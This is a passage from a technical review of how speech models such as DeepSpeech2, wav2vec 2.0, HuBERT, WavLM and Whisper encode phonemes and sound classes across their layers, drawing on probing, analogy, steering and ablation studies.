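Belinkov suggests that a network trained on text needs to tell sounds apart only as an intermediate step, so the layers next to the output adapt to the text instead. Of the possible explanations, this one fits the evidence best, and its logic extends beyond spelling. It would explain why most networks trained on phone labels show no fall in score at the top layers, and why a network trained on images can show one without any letters. To test it decisively, researchers would need to train the same network on the same recordings, once to output phones and once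 to output letters, and probe every layer of both versions, because existing comparisons also change the architecture or the data.

The closest tests of the explanation also used the lighter model, where accuracy fell less than in DeepSpeech2, the model that prompted the explanation. Phoneme accuracy fell by 5 to 13% at the lighter model's last layer, while phone accuracy in DeepSpeech2 fell by about 20% at the sixth recurrent layer and by another 20% at the seventh. Even a complete explanation of the fall would not explain why DeepSpeech2's fifth recurrent layer, the last before the fall, already scores below the spectrogram, which is puzzling if deeper layers build the sound categories.

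## Where sound classes are most readable in transformer models

Most current speech recognisers use transformer layers, and many start as self-supervised models. In these networks, probes identify phonemes and articulatory properties much better from the middle or upper layers than from the lowest ones. Accuracy still falls near the top of some models, but it stays well above its level in the lowest layers, which it did not do in DeepSpeech2.

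### The middle layers of wav2vec 2.0

The self-supervised model wav2vec 2.0 takes the raw waveform as input instead of a spectrogram. Seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into one vector every 20 milliseconds, each covering about 25 milliseconds of sound. These vectors then pass through 12 transformer layers, or 24 in the large version.

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, measured the phonetic information in each layer without training a probe. They averaged the vectors over the middle third of every phone, where the neighbouring sounds affect it least, and sorted the averages into 500 clusters. They calculated how much knowing a phone's cluster reduces uncertainty about which of 39 phones it is. In the 12-layer model, the clusters were most informative at layers 6 and 7.

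In the 24-layer model, trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, phone information peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. It dipped in the layers between, which were the most informative about words. Pasad and colleagues attribute the dip to the larger training set, because the same network trained on 960 hours did not show it. The dip may not affect a trained classifier. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) reports that phone classifiers tested on all 24 layers of a wav2vec 2.0 model had the lowest error rates on layers 10 to 21.

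The training task may explain the decline towards the top. The network has to match the output of its own convolutional layers to pick out the true content of a hidden stretch from decoys. Pasad and colleagues compared each transformer layer with that output and found that the layers first became less similar to it and then more similar again, apart from the last one or two.

The lowest layers are a reasonable stand-in for a spectrogram. In the large models, the layers from the fourth convolutional to the second transformer layer had a similarity to ordinary spectrogram features above 0.75, out of a maximum of 1. This helps in comparing wav2vec 2.0 with DeepSpeech2, because the studies of manner and place in wav2vec 2.0 did not train a probe on the spectrogram.

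### Manner, place and voicing

English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen (2022), in *Domain-Informed Probing of wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings for Phonetic Features*, tested whether the 12-layer model encodes manner and place of articulation. They averaged each layer's vectors within each of the 175,232 labelled phones in TIMIT's training recordings. They trained a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units to identify the phone from these averages, and scored its predictions on whether they had the right manner and place. Scores were high around layer 7 and dropped in later layers. The paper charts the accuracies but doesn't give exact figures.

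English and colleagues used a version that was already a recogniser, fine-tuned to output letters. Fine-tuning changes the transformer layers as well as the final layer, which outputs the letters, and Pasad and colleagues found that it changes the upper transformer layers most. English and colleagues considered the fine-tuning irrelevant because they removed the final layer, but they kept the transformer layers. Their results therefore describe a network trained to output letters, which makes them more comparable with those for DeepSpeech2.

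As a control, they replaced the vectors with random numbers from the same range, and accuracy fell below 2% per phone. This shows only that the probe used the vectors. They also drew the test and training examples from the same set of recordings and don't mention keeping the speakers apart, so the accuracies may be somewhat too high. This matters less when comparing layers, since every layer had the same advantage.

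The probe's mistakes also changed with depth. English and colleagues grouped the stops, fricatives and affricates by how the probe confused them. At the output of the convolutional layers, TIMIT's labels for stop closures formed their own group, as expected for near-silence. By layer 12, each closure was next to its own stop, so the closure of [k], for example, was beside [k]. Silence contains almost nothing to identify the stop, so the information must have come from the surrounding sound. The layers had linked the two parts of each stop, but they could do this without a category of stops.

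In a follow-up study, *Discovering Phonetic Feature Event Patterns in Transformer Embeddings* (2023), English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen trained separate probes for voicing, nasality and frication (the hissing noise of a fricative). They again trained the probes on phone averages, but tested them on 258,040 single vectors from TIMIT's test recordings, whose speakers were not in the training data. Voicing and nasality were most readable at layer 8 and frication at layer 6, and all three scores fell at layer 12.

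Accuracy was high at every layer, but only about 7% of TIMIT's frames are nasals, so a probe that always predicted "not nasal" would be right about 93% of the time. The differences in accuracy between layers are more informative than the scores themselves.

A further check, which does not depend on that baseline, is whether the nasal and fricative probes both give positive results for the same vector. They never should, because no English phone is both a nasal and a fricative. Both were positive in 467 of the 1,680 test recordings, but only 12 times at layer 9, mostly where a nasal and a fricative were close together. English and colleagues suggest that the probes captured a constraint on which features can occur together. A simpler explanation is that each probe was accurate at that layer, since two accurate probes would rarely both be positive for the same vector.

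### Single vectors, as in 2017

Averaging over a phone smooths out noise and gives the probe more sound to work with, so it could exaggerate the gain from depth. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* comes closest to the 2017 method. It trained linear probes on single vectors from the 12-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, before any fine-tuning. A forced aligner labelled the LibriSpeech recordings with 42 categories, including three for silence and other non-speech. The most common phoneme made up 11.6% of the frames.

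| Layer | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 51% | 46% |
| Transformer 1 | 72% | 70% |
| Transformer 3 | 78% | 75% |
| Transformer 6 | 84% | 84% |
| Transformer 9 | 85% | 86% |
| Transformer 10 | 84% | 87% |
| Transformer 11 | 74% | 87% |
| Transformer 12 | 74% | 87% |

Accuracy rises by 34 points in wav2vec 2.0 and 41 points in HuBERT from the last convolutional layer to the best transformer layer. In DeepSpeech2, a linear probe scored 31.6% on the spectrogram and 29.9% on the best recurrent layer. The labels and recordings differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the labels alone are very unlikely to explain why accuracy falls slightly in DeepSpeech2 and rises so much in the other two models.

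More than half of the rise in each model occurs at the first transformer layer, which is the first to combine information from across the recording. A 25-millisecond slice is often not enough to identify a phoneme, so a layer that adds some of the surrounding sound can help a great deal. The rest of the rise is spread over several layers and is harder to explain by access to context, because the first transformer layer can already draw on the whole recording.

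The gain is probably smaller for sound classes than for phonemes, where accuracy rises from 51% to 85%, because scoring the same answers by class can raise the lower figure much more than the higher one. If the 51% became 80% and the 85% became 95%, the gain would shrink from 34 points to 15.

### The training target moves the peak

HuBERT's accuracy stays at 87% up to its last layer, while that of wav2vec 2.0 drops by ten points after layer 10. The two models have nearly the same architecture, which suggests that the difference comes from training. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, looked for such differences in eleven models using canonical correlation analysis. This method looks for weighted sums of two sets of numbers that are as closely correlated as possible:

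$$\rho_1 = \max_{v,\,w}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(v^\top h,\; w^\top y\big)$$

Here h is a layer's average vector for a phone, and y is a list of 39 numbers, with a 1 for that phone and zeros elsewhere. The weights v combine the numbers in h, and the weights w assign a value to each phone. If w gave every nasal a 1 and every other phone a 0, the correlation would be high when some weighted sum of h separated nasals from other phones. The method then finds more pairs of weights, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and takes a weighted average of their correlations. The resulting score does not separate differences between sound classes from differences within them.

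In wav2vec 2.0 and a multilingual version of it, the score peaked in the middle layers. In HuBERT and WavLM, whose training targets come from a transformer layer, it peaked in higher layers. In a network with random weights, the score changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these peaks.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that another network can use the information. Layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model had a fairly high score for phones, about 0.6, but Pasad and colleagues could not get a recogniser trained on either layer to converge.

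HuBERT differs from wav2vec 2.0 in its training task (it predicts a cluster label instead of picking the true target from among decoys) and in the source of its targets. To separate these two differences, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on the same 831 hours of Dutch in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*: two wav2vec 2.0 models, two first-round HuBERT models with acoustic targets, and two second-round HuBERT models with targets from a first-round model's sixth layer. All six had 12 transformer layers, and the two models of each kind started from different random weights.

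The researchers averaged the vectors over each phone and projected them onto the directions that best separate the phones. They then used the silhouette score to measure how distinct the phone groups were. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, the score for phones peaked in the earlier layers, after the peak for acoustic detail and before the peak for words at layer 7. In second-round HuBERT, phone structure peaked near the top and remained strong in the last layer. Both rounds of HuBERT learn in the same way, so the second round's new training targets must have moved the peak.

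*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) had reached the same conclusion for English. The result fits Belinkov's suggestion that the layers next to the output adapt to what the network has to produce. Phonetic structure declines towards the top layers if the training targets describe raw acoustics, but lasts if the targets already contain some phonetic structure.

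The Dutch study also shows when the structure appears during training. De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared their models with a wav2vec 2.0 model trained by other researchers on 900 hours of environmental sound without speech. This is a stricter baseline than random weights because the model has learned a lot about sound in general. The speech-trained wav2vec 2.0 model began to beat the baseline on phones, syllables and words after about 10,000 training steps. The order of the layers emerged between 10,000 and 50,000 steps and changed little afterwards. Most scores had levelled off by 100,000 steps, and continuing to 200,000 added very little.

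The test recordings all came from one man reading audiobooks, so differences between voices didn't affect the results. But the results also don't show how consistent the phone groups are across speakers. The scores are for individual phones, so they don't show when vowels first separate from stops.

### Two recognisers with sounds removed

In *Under the Hood*, Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026) probed two speech recognisers. One was a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech. The other was Whisper large-v3, whose encoder has 32 transformer layers. OpenAI trained Whisper on 5 million hours of transcribed audio, without a self-supervised stage.

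The test material was 60 English words and 60 pseudowords, spoken by one woman. Each pseudoword shares its last two syllables with a real word, as "nastonomy" does with "taxonomy". The researchers studied one consonant in each item, an [m], [n], [l] or English r at the start of the last syllable. Three probes trained on TIMIT predicted the consonant's place, manner and voicing from the average of its vectors.

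Each item came in five versions. The first was intact, and the second had noise added over the consonant. In the third, noise replaced the consonant and the edges of the neighbouring sounds, which often contain traces of the consonant because the tongue and lips are already moving. In the fourth, silence replaced the same stretch. In the fifth, silence replaced only the consonant, which left the traces in place.

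The probes did best at layer 16 of wav2vec 2.0 and at layer 25 or 26 of Whisper (the paper gives both numbers), with little difference between neighbouring layers. The table shows how many of the 60 consonants all three probes got right at these layers, counted from the paper's lists.

| Version | wav2vec 2.0, words | wav2vec 2.0, pseudowords | Whisper, words | Whisper, pseudowords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
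| Intact | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Noise added | 51 | 42 | 54 | 55 |
| Silence, traces kept | 53 | 48 | 38 | 42 |
| Silence, traces mostly removed | 37 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Noise, traces mostly removed | 21 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

In wav2vec 2.0, the probes correctly identified 53 of 60 consonants that were missing from the recording, so the vector for a given moment can contain a good deal of information about a sound inferred from its surroundings. A high probe score on a deep layer is therefore not evidence that the layer represents the audio at that moment particularly well.

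How wav2vec 2.0 encodes a missing consonant depends partly on the word. When silence replaced the consonant and few traces of it remained, the probes were right for 37 consonants in words but only 22 in pseudowords. The sounds next to the gap are much the same in a word and its paired pseudoword, so most of the difference probably comes from the earlier syllables. Across all layers and versions, words had a statistically significant advantage for place and manner in wav2vec 2.0, but not in Whisper.

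Gessinger and colleagues suggest that Whisper's text units are responsible, since these are fragments of words and a pseudoword may consist of familiar fragments. Alternatively, Whisper may rely on its decoder for knowledge of words. The researchers did not probe the decoder, because its vectors correspond to pieces of text rather than moments of sound.

Both models gave more correct answers in the last third of their layers than in the first third, for all three properties. The odds of a correct answer for manner were about 18 times higher in wav2vec 2.0 and about 116 times higher in Whisper. But these figures combine all five versions, four of which have a damaged or missing consonant. The wav2vec 2.0 probes did very well on intact consonants even in the early layers, so the increase for that model mostly reflects better recovery of damaged sounds. In Whisper, the early layers gave poor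 results for the place and manner of intact consonants too, so these also became easier to identify in later layers.

Even at the best layers, the errors tend to follow the acoustics. When noise replaced the consonant, 74% of the confusions in wav2vec 2.0 and 56% in Whisper were with fricatives, which also have a hissing sound. When silence replaced it, the most common wrong answers were stops, which also contain a silent gap, at 31% and 41%. Both recognisers did better with silence than with noise, whereas human listeners often hear a missing sound as present when noise covers the gap, but not when the gap is silent.

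Among the four consonants, [n] had the best results by far. With silence and few traces, the Whisper probes correctly identified all 17 instances of [n] in pseudowords, but only one of the 15 instances of [l]. However, they also labelled 13 instances of other consonants as [n], so only 17 of their 30 [n] labels were right. Gessinger and colleagues point out that [n] is very common both in conversation and in TIMIT, which they used to train the probes. It may therefore be a good guess when there is little evidence about the sound.

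### Words in the upper layers

If a deep layer can help restore a missing consonant from the rest of the word, it probably contains information about the word itself. Showing this is difficult, because a layer that encodes the phonemes of "cat" and their order already identifies the word. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* therefore removed the phonemes first. For every vector $h_t$, it used linear regression to predict the vector from the phoneme label $p_t$ alone, and kept what was left:

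$$r_t = h_t - \hat{h}(p_t)$$

The prediction $\hat{h}(p_t)$ is roughly the average vector for that phoneme. Subtracting it from the vector for the vowel in "cat" removes what that vector has in common with those for the same vowel in "map" and "hand". If a probe can still identify the word from the remainder, the original vector must contain more than the identity of the current phoneme.

The subtraction reduced the accuracy of the phoneme probe from 84–87% to less than 30% in most of the middle and upper layers, still above the 11.6% majority baseline. It hardly affected the word probe, which identified the word from a single vector with slightly more than 90% accuracy both before and after, at its best layers (7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0, 9 and 10 in HuBERT).

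The vector could still contain the neighbouring phonemes, so the study also subtracted the average vector for each triphone, a phoneme with the ones before and after it. Accuracy for words of three to six phonemes then dropped substantially, but at the best layers it remained well above 50.3%, the score from always choosing the most common word for a given triphone. These layers therefore contain information about a word beyond three-sound sequences, though it may still be information about longer sequences, which the study did not remove.

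The word scores may be too high. The study trained and tested its probes on different fifths of the data, but if vectors from the same spoken word ended up in both parts, a probe could partly recognise the recording rather than the word. This would raise the word scores more than the phoneme scores, because most words occur far less often than any phoneme.

Word information doesn't necessarily replace phoneme information. At the layers where words were most readable, the phoneme probe still scored 84% in wav2vec 2.0 and 86 to 87% in HuBERT. In the Dutch second-round HuBERT models, information about meaning and grammar peaked at lower layers than phone structure did and declined in the last layer. The dip in the wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 60,000 hours is the best evidence here for a trade-off between word and phoneme information.

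When Pasad and colleagues compared the large model before and after fine-tuning on letters, word information had increased throughout layers 19 to 24, but phone information had not always increased. The pretrained weights in the top layers may even hinder fine-tuning. In the 12-layer model, the researchers reset the top three layers to random weights before fine-tuning on ten minutes of speech, and the word error rate on clean recordings fell from 49.0% to 44.1%.

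### Why the result differs from 2017

Depth helps in these models even with single vectors, so averaging over time doesn't explain the rise. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, because the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models were trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, the same corpus as DeepSpeech2.

Self-supervised training could explain why transformer layers make sound classes easier to read, and it clearly affects which layer is best. But place, manner and voicing also became easier to read in the higher layers of Whisper, which had no such training. This rise doesn't show that Whisper's encoder does better than its input, because Gessinger and colleagues did not train a probe on its spectrogram. In DeepSpeech2, probe accuracy rose through most of the recurrent layers without reaching the level of the spectrogram.

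Context probably explains part of the difference. None of these studies gave the probe on the convolutional layer a window of neighbouring vectors, which would be the fairest comparison. In DeepSpeech2, such a window raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points, much less than the gaps of 34 and 41 points between the lowest and best layers here. Access to context is also not enough by itself. The recurrent layers of DeepSpeech2 had it too, and so did the Dutch study's comparison model, which was trained on environmental sound and separated phones less well than the models trained on speech.

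A less obvious possibility is that the models differ because of their convolutional layers. The transformer layers in wav2vec 2.0 take as input short, closely spaced vectors that still resemble a spectrogram. The recurrent layers in DeepSpeech2 take the output of the second convolutional layer, where phone accuracy has already dropped sharply. Skipped frames explain only part of that drop. Belinkov and Glass did not retrain the network with narrower filters, so the effect of filter width remains untested.

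The studies also used different labels. Belinkov and Glass tested the six sound classes directly, while the transformer studies measured phonemes, articulatory properties or the separation of individual phones. The transformer results are strong evidence that phonemes become easier to read in deeper layers, but weaker evidence that the broad classes do.

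## How sound classes are arranged inside a model, and what happens when they are altered

A good probe score shows that a layer's vectors contain information about a sound class, but not how the layer arranges it. A network could store each nasal as a separate item, or it could mark all nasals in the same way, so that [m] differs from [b] just as [n] differs from [d]. A probe might score equally well in both cases. Probing also doesn't change the network, so it can't show whether altering the network's representation of a class would change the output.

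### Arithmetic with sounds

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, looked for shared markings of this kind in the 24-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. [b] differs from [p] in voicing, and [d] differs from [t] in the same way. If a layer represents voicing as the same shift in every stop, subtracting [t] from [d] should isolate the shift, and adding it to [p] should give something close to [b]:

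$$r_{[b]} \approx r_{[d]} - r_{[t]} + r_{[p]}$$

Here r is the average of a phone's vectors over its duration. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, [d] is (3, 1), [t] is (1, 1) and [p] is (1, 4). Then [d] − [t] + [p] is (3, 4), so [b] should lie near that point.

The researchers generated such analogies from PanPhon, a database that lists the phonological features of thousands of phones. Four phones form an analogy if the first differs from the second in exactly the same features as the third does from the fourth. Many analogies stay within one sound class, like the one above, but others cross classes. For example, [m] should be close to [n] − [d] + [b], because [m] differs from [b] in the same way as [n] does from [d]. TIMIT's test recordings supplied 236 sets of four phones, and VoxAngeles, a collection of words from 95 languages other than English, supplied 468. Together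 the sets cover 19 features.

To score an analogy, the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The analogy for [b] succeeds if

$$\cos(b, \text{other phones}) \;<\; \cos(b,\; d - t + p) \;<\; \cos(b, b')$$

where each term is an average over 1,000 random samples and b′ is a [b] from another utterance. The calculated [b] must therefore resemble real [b]s more than other phones do, though it may resemble them less than they resemble each other. The table gives the share of analogies that succeeded, using the best layer of each model. Cepstral coefficients are a compact description of the overall shape of the spectrum, and a mel spectrogram is a spectrogram with its frequencies spaced to match human hearing.

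| Representation | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Cepstral coefficients | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

All three models learned from English audio alone, yet about two thirds of the VoxAngeles analogies contain at least one phone that TIMIT lacks. WavLM's 93% is therefore hard to explain as the result of memorising English phones.

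The lower limit is fairly easy to pass. The "other phones" include vowels, so a calculated vector that landed anywhere among the stops might already be closer to [b] than the average phone is. However, each sum combines three randomly chosen recordings, whose individual peculiarities pull it away from [b]. Choi and colleagues also compared the shifts directly, testing whether [b] − [p] resembles [d] − [t] more than it resembles a mismatched difference. The models again beat the spectral representations, but only 36 of TIMIT's 236 sets were suitable for this test.

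### Why the input does so badly here

In DeepSpeech2, probes identified sound classes better from the spectrogram than from any recurrent layer. The analogy test, which seems to show the opposite, measures something different. It uses cosine similarity, which, like k-means clustering, is also affected by the numbers in each vector that mostly reflect loudness or the speaker's voice. A trained probe can ignore those numbers, so a spectrogram could contain everything a probe needs to tell stops from nasals and still fail every analogy.

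The size of the gap also depends heavily on how the input is prepared. The 19% for cepstral coefficients comes from computing them over a whole recording and then selecting the part for each phone. When Choi and colleagues cut out the audio of each phone first, the success rate rose to 67% on TIMIT and 50% on VoxAngeles. That is higher than wav2vec 2.0 on both collections and higher than HuBERT on VoxAngeles. They suspect the improvement comes from adjusting the loudness for each phone separately. Only WavLM scores well above this stronger baseline on both collections.

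Context explains part of the models' advantage. Their success rates fell when they, too, received each phone cut out of its recording. Averaging over the phone does not seem to explain the advantage. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026), Choi, Yeo and colleagues repeated the test with only the vector at the centre of each phone, and the success rates were about as high and often higher.

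The models themselves probably also differ in how well they separate sounds, because the method of measurement can't be the whole explanation. The spectrogram also did better than DeepSpeech2's recurrent layers when Belinkov and Glass used clustering instead of a probe, while researchers using trained probes have found large gains from depth in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Running the analogy test on DeepSpeech2 would help settle this, but Choi and colleagues did not test any recogniser trained on text. They did test two versions of a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to output phones. Fine-tuning raised the success rate at nearly every layer, much as training on phone labels helped in older networks.

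In WavLM, the success rate of the analogies rises and falls several times from the lowest layer to the highest. Vowel analogies first peak within the lowest ten layers. Consonant analogies peak between layers 10 and 20, and on TIMIT they also have an earlier peak. Both groups score highest at the last layer. Choi and colleagues suggest that a vowel can be recognised from a short moment of sound, whereas the cues to a consonant spread into neighbouring sounds, so a layer needs more context to represent it. The height of the last peak is less certain, because their test of the shifts mostly scored best in intermediate layers.

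### Adding a feature and listening to the result

If a feature corresponds to a direction in the vectors, moving a sound along that direction should change how it sounds. To test this, Choi and colleagues first computed a vector for each of eight features. For a consonant feature such as [strident], which marks loud hissing sounds like [s], this is

$$v = \text{mean}(r \mid \text{strident}) - \text{mean}(r \mid \text{not strident})$$

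with both averages taken over consonants only. They then chose a phone in a test recording and added a multiple of v to each of its vectors in WavLM's last layer:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \lambda v$$

With λ = 1, the phone's vector moves by the average difference between strident and other consonants. With λ = −1, it moves equally far in the other direction. The researchers passed the edited vectors to a vocoder, a separate network they had trained to turn WavLM's vectors back into audio, and measured the resulting sound. They did this for 3,000 recordings per feature, with values of λ between −5 and 5.

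For stridency, they measured the sound's average frequency, weighted by strength, which should rise as hissing is added at high frequencies. This average rose steadily with λ. In one example, they applied the vector to a [b]. As λ increased, noise appeared above 4,000 hertz and the stop's release burst vanished, giving the stop some properties of a fricative.

The burst is lost because most strident consonants in English are fricatives. The difference between the strident and non-strident averages therefore includes many other properties that separate fricatives from the remaining consonants, so the researchers' stridency vector is partly a vector for a sound class. The nasal vector had a comparable effect on [b], weakening the burst and adding a low murmur like that of [m]. All eight features changed the measurements in the expected direction. The changes were gradual, which matters for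 whether such directions count as categories.

The vectors for nasality, voicing and sonority also point in partly similar directions, as expected, since all nasals are sonorants and nearly all sonorants are voiced. A vector computed from one pair of phones, such as [b] and [p], typically had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the vector computed from all the phones. So [d] − [t] contains a voicing shift mixed with details specific to those two sounds, and the equation in the paper's title holds only approximately.

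Vectors computed from cepstral coefficients had almost no consistent effect on the resynthesised sound, even in the version that succeeded on 67% of the analogies. This is better evidence than the success rates that WavLM has an advantage over its input, because preparing the audio differently did not remove that gap.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested few models and can't say why the models differ. They used only PanPhon's features, so it is unclear whether the directions represent phonological groupings or merely consistent phonetic differences. They also used only one type of vocoder, which may have caused some of the effects. For instance, a vocoder trained on ordinary speech might remove a burst that accompanies strong hissing, because the two rarely occur together.

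For speech recognition, the experiment's largest limit is that the researchers changed WavLM's last layer and sent the result to the vocoder, so no later layer of WavLM had to compute anything from the altered vectors. In this respect, the vocoder resembles a probe that outputs sound instead of a label. The experiment shows that the vectors contain stridency in an adjustable form, but it does not test whether a recogniser would write a different letter after the change.

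### Recognising phones by their features

Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, used the feature directions to build a simple phone recogniser. For every frame t and feature i, they measured how far WavLM's vector lies along the feature's direction:

$$m_{t,i} = \frac{4}{d_i}\,(r_t \cdot v_i - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the midpoint between the average for phones with the feature and the average for all other phones, and $d_i$ is the distance between those averages. A frame typical of nasals scores 2 on the nasal scale, and one typical of other sounds scores −2. The scores form a map of features over time. The method places phone boundaries where the map changes sharply, then chooses the phone whose PanPhon features best match the scores between boundaries.

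Directions estimated from 18 TIMIT sentences, less than a minute of speech, worked about as well as directions from all 4,620 training sentences. The method can also name phones it had no examples of, because it needs only a list of their features. Given the correct phone boundaries, its error rate on VoxAngeles was 6.4% for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4% for phones that don't. Confusing two similar phones counts as only a fraction of an error, so choosing a similar English phone in place of an unfamiliar one would score quite well. Even so, the small difference is good evidence that WavLM represents phones as combinations of features.

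These directions don't capture everything that distinguishes phones. When the method had to find the boundaries itself, its error rate on TIMIT was 22.9%, compared with 7.2% for a WavLM model fine-tuned on the same labels with CTC. On VoxAngeles their error rates were close, at 24.3% and 22.4%.

The boundary errors made by Bharadwaj and colleagues' method vary by sound class. It missed 57% of the boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and an approximant, where the sound changes gradually. It also split 20% of stops in two, compared with 4% of vowels, even though they had added separate scales for a stop's closure and its release. PanPhon gives a stop one set of features for its whole length, but WavLM's vectors change considerably between the silent closure and the burst at release.

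The vector for a single frame also encodes features of the neighbouring phones. Choi and colleagues found that analogies hold for the previous and the next phone as well as for the current one, mostly in the later layers, but hardly at all two phones away. The direction for a feature depends on which phone it describes. The vector for "this phone is voiced" is nearly at right angles to the vector for "the previous phone is voiced", so one vector can encode both facts and keep them distinct.

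### Units that respond to sound classes

A direction usually involves many numbers in a vector. Other researchers have looked for single units that stand for a sound, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. They hope each unit will then respond to one recognisable property.

In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) applied the method to a HuBERT model fine-tuned to output letters. The autoencoder turned vectors of 1,024 numbers from the last layer into 4,096 units, with about 3% of them active. Parra clustered the results for TIMIT and found four clusters with clear links to silence, vowels or stops. Among the units whose activity varied most, four responded more strongly to affricates than to other classes, while at least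 three responded to every class.

Parra's study bears more directly on sound classes than the other autoencoder studies do, and it examines a layer right next to the letter output. But Parra did not train a second autoencoder on the spectrogram for comparison, so a unit that detects silence or a burst may only be passing on an event that is already plain in the input. Parra also did not switch any units off, so the study can't show whether the recogniser needs them.

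In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of smaller versions of HuBERT and Whisper. Each autoencoder had 6,144 units, about 50 of which were active per frame. The researchers labelled a unit with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the unit was active. In the last layer, at least one active unit had the correct label in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This measure is generous because only one of the dozens of active units needs the correct label, and it concerns single phonemes rather than sound classes.

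The units also depend partly on chance. When Aparin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on HuBERT's last layer from a different random start, it reproduced about half of the units. At the first layer, it reproduced only 7%. So a unit that responds to affricates could be a product of one training run unless it also appears in others.

They then deleted units, using recordings of five people reading the letters of the alphabet. They had to delete 1,152 units, or 19%, before the spoken letter "A" became almost impossible to identify. The other vowels remained fairly easy to identify until more than 27% were gone. So some units matter more for one vowel than for the others, but no small group of units stores that vowel. A single direction could still represent a feature, since a direction can combine small contributions from many units.

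Some researchers have examined a model's neurons directly, without an autoencoder. Reid's blog post *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) reports acoustic features inside Whisper that people can interpret, and offers a way to listen to them. *Beyond Transcription*, by Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, summarises Reid's finding as encoder neurons that align with phoneme-like patterns. Such neurons are evidence about individual sounds. Showing that Whisper groups sounds into classes would require neurons that respond, for example, to most stops and little else.

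In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons specific to particular groups of phones in MelHuBERT, a variant of HuBERT that takes a spectrogram as input. They divided the phones into vowels, voiced consonants and voiceless consonants. They assigned a neuron to a group if at least 80% of that group's phones, but less than 80% of each other group's, activated it more often than chance. In a map of the phones based on which neurons each one activates, nasals sat together and semivowels lay between the vowels and the other consonants.

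Lin and colleagues then removed about 80% of the neurons in the model's feedforward layers, which hold most of its weights, and continued the training. Phone recognition declined less when they kept the neurons they had identified than when they kept those with the largest weights. The identified neurons are evidently useful, but they included neurons for individual phones, pitch and the speaker's gender, so the result can't be attributed to the three broad groups alone. The researchers reported direct erasure only for gender, not for vowels or consonants, and used a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers. Erasing the neurons for female voices raised the error rate by 18.6 points for women and by 4.1 for men.

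### Whether a recogniser uses the classes

No published experiment seems to have removed the direction for a sound class from a speech recogniser and counted the resulting word errors. That would be the most direct test of whether the recogniser uses the sound classes that probes can detect in it. Several studies have done parts of this experiment.

The closest is Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, which edits directions for languages instead of sound classes. The researchers averaged a recogniser's vectors for each of 16 languages and found the 15 directions along which those averages differ. On speech in one language, they then replaced that part of every vector with the average for another language B:

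$$h \leftarrow h - \text{proj}(h) + \text{proj}(c_B)$$

Here proj keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the 15 directions, and $c_B$ is the average for B. Unlike the edit to WavLM's last layer, this one began several layers before the end of the network, which then produced its output from the altered vectors.

In two recognisers that output phonemes, the edit eliminated 86 to 88% of the correct answers for phonemes that occur in the original language but not in B. Accuracy fell far less for phonemes common to both languages. Editing 15 random directions by the same amount changed very little, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the damage. In Whisper, the edit raised the probability of B as the predicted language and moved the transcript towards B. These results show that a few directions can control which sounds a recogniser outputs. Yanuka and colleagues could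 use much the same procedure with averages for stops and nasals instead of averages for languages.

Aparin and colleagues measured word errors after an edit meant to stop Whisper from transcribing speech where there is none. Adjusting 100 autoencoder units reduced these false detections from 37% of recordings to 11% and raised the word error rate only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the adjustment raised the word error rate to 98.4%. A large rise in errors after an edit to a class direction would therefore prove little unless it were compared with the effect of an equally strong edit to some other direction.

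*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) comes closer to examining individual sounds. In assimilation, a sound takes on a property of its neighbour, as when the n of "green" becomes an m before the b of "bag". The study swaps activations between recordings inside a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and checks whether the probability of the letter m changes. This tests how the recogniser maps sound to spelling, but [n] and [m] are both nasals, so the swap concerns place of articulation within one class.

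Glazer and colleagues studied sentences in which the speaker uses an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "lice" in "white lice". Whisper transcribed the wrong word in 153 of 700 cases. Replacing the activations of selected components with those produced by white noise recovered the spoken word in 136 of these, and editing the encoder alone was enough in 130. The encoder clearly affects which of two similar-sounding words Whisper writes, but the edits changed whole components rather than isolating any property of the sounds.

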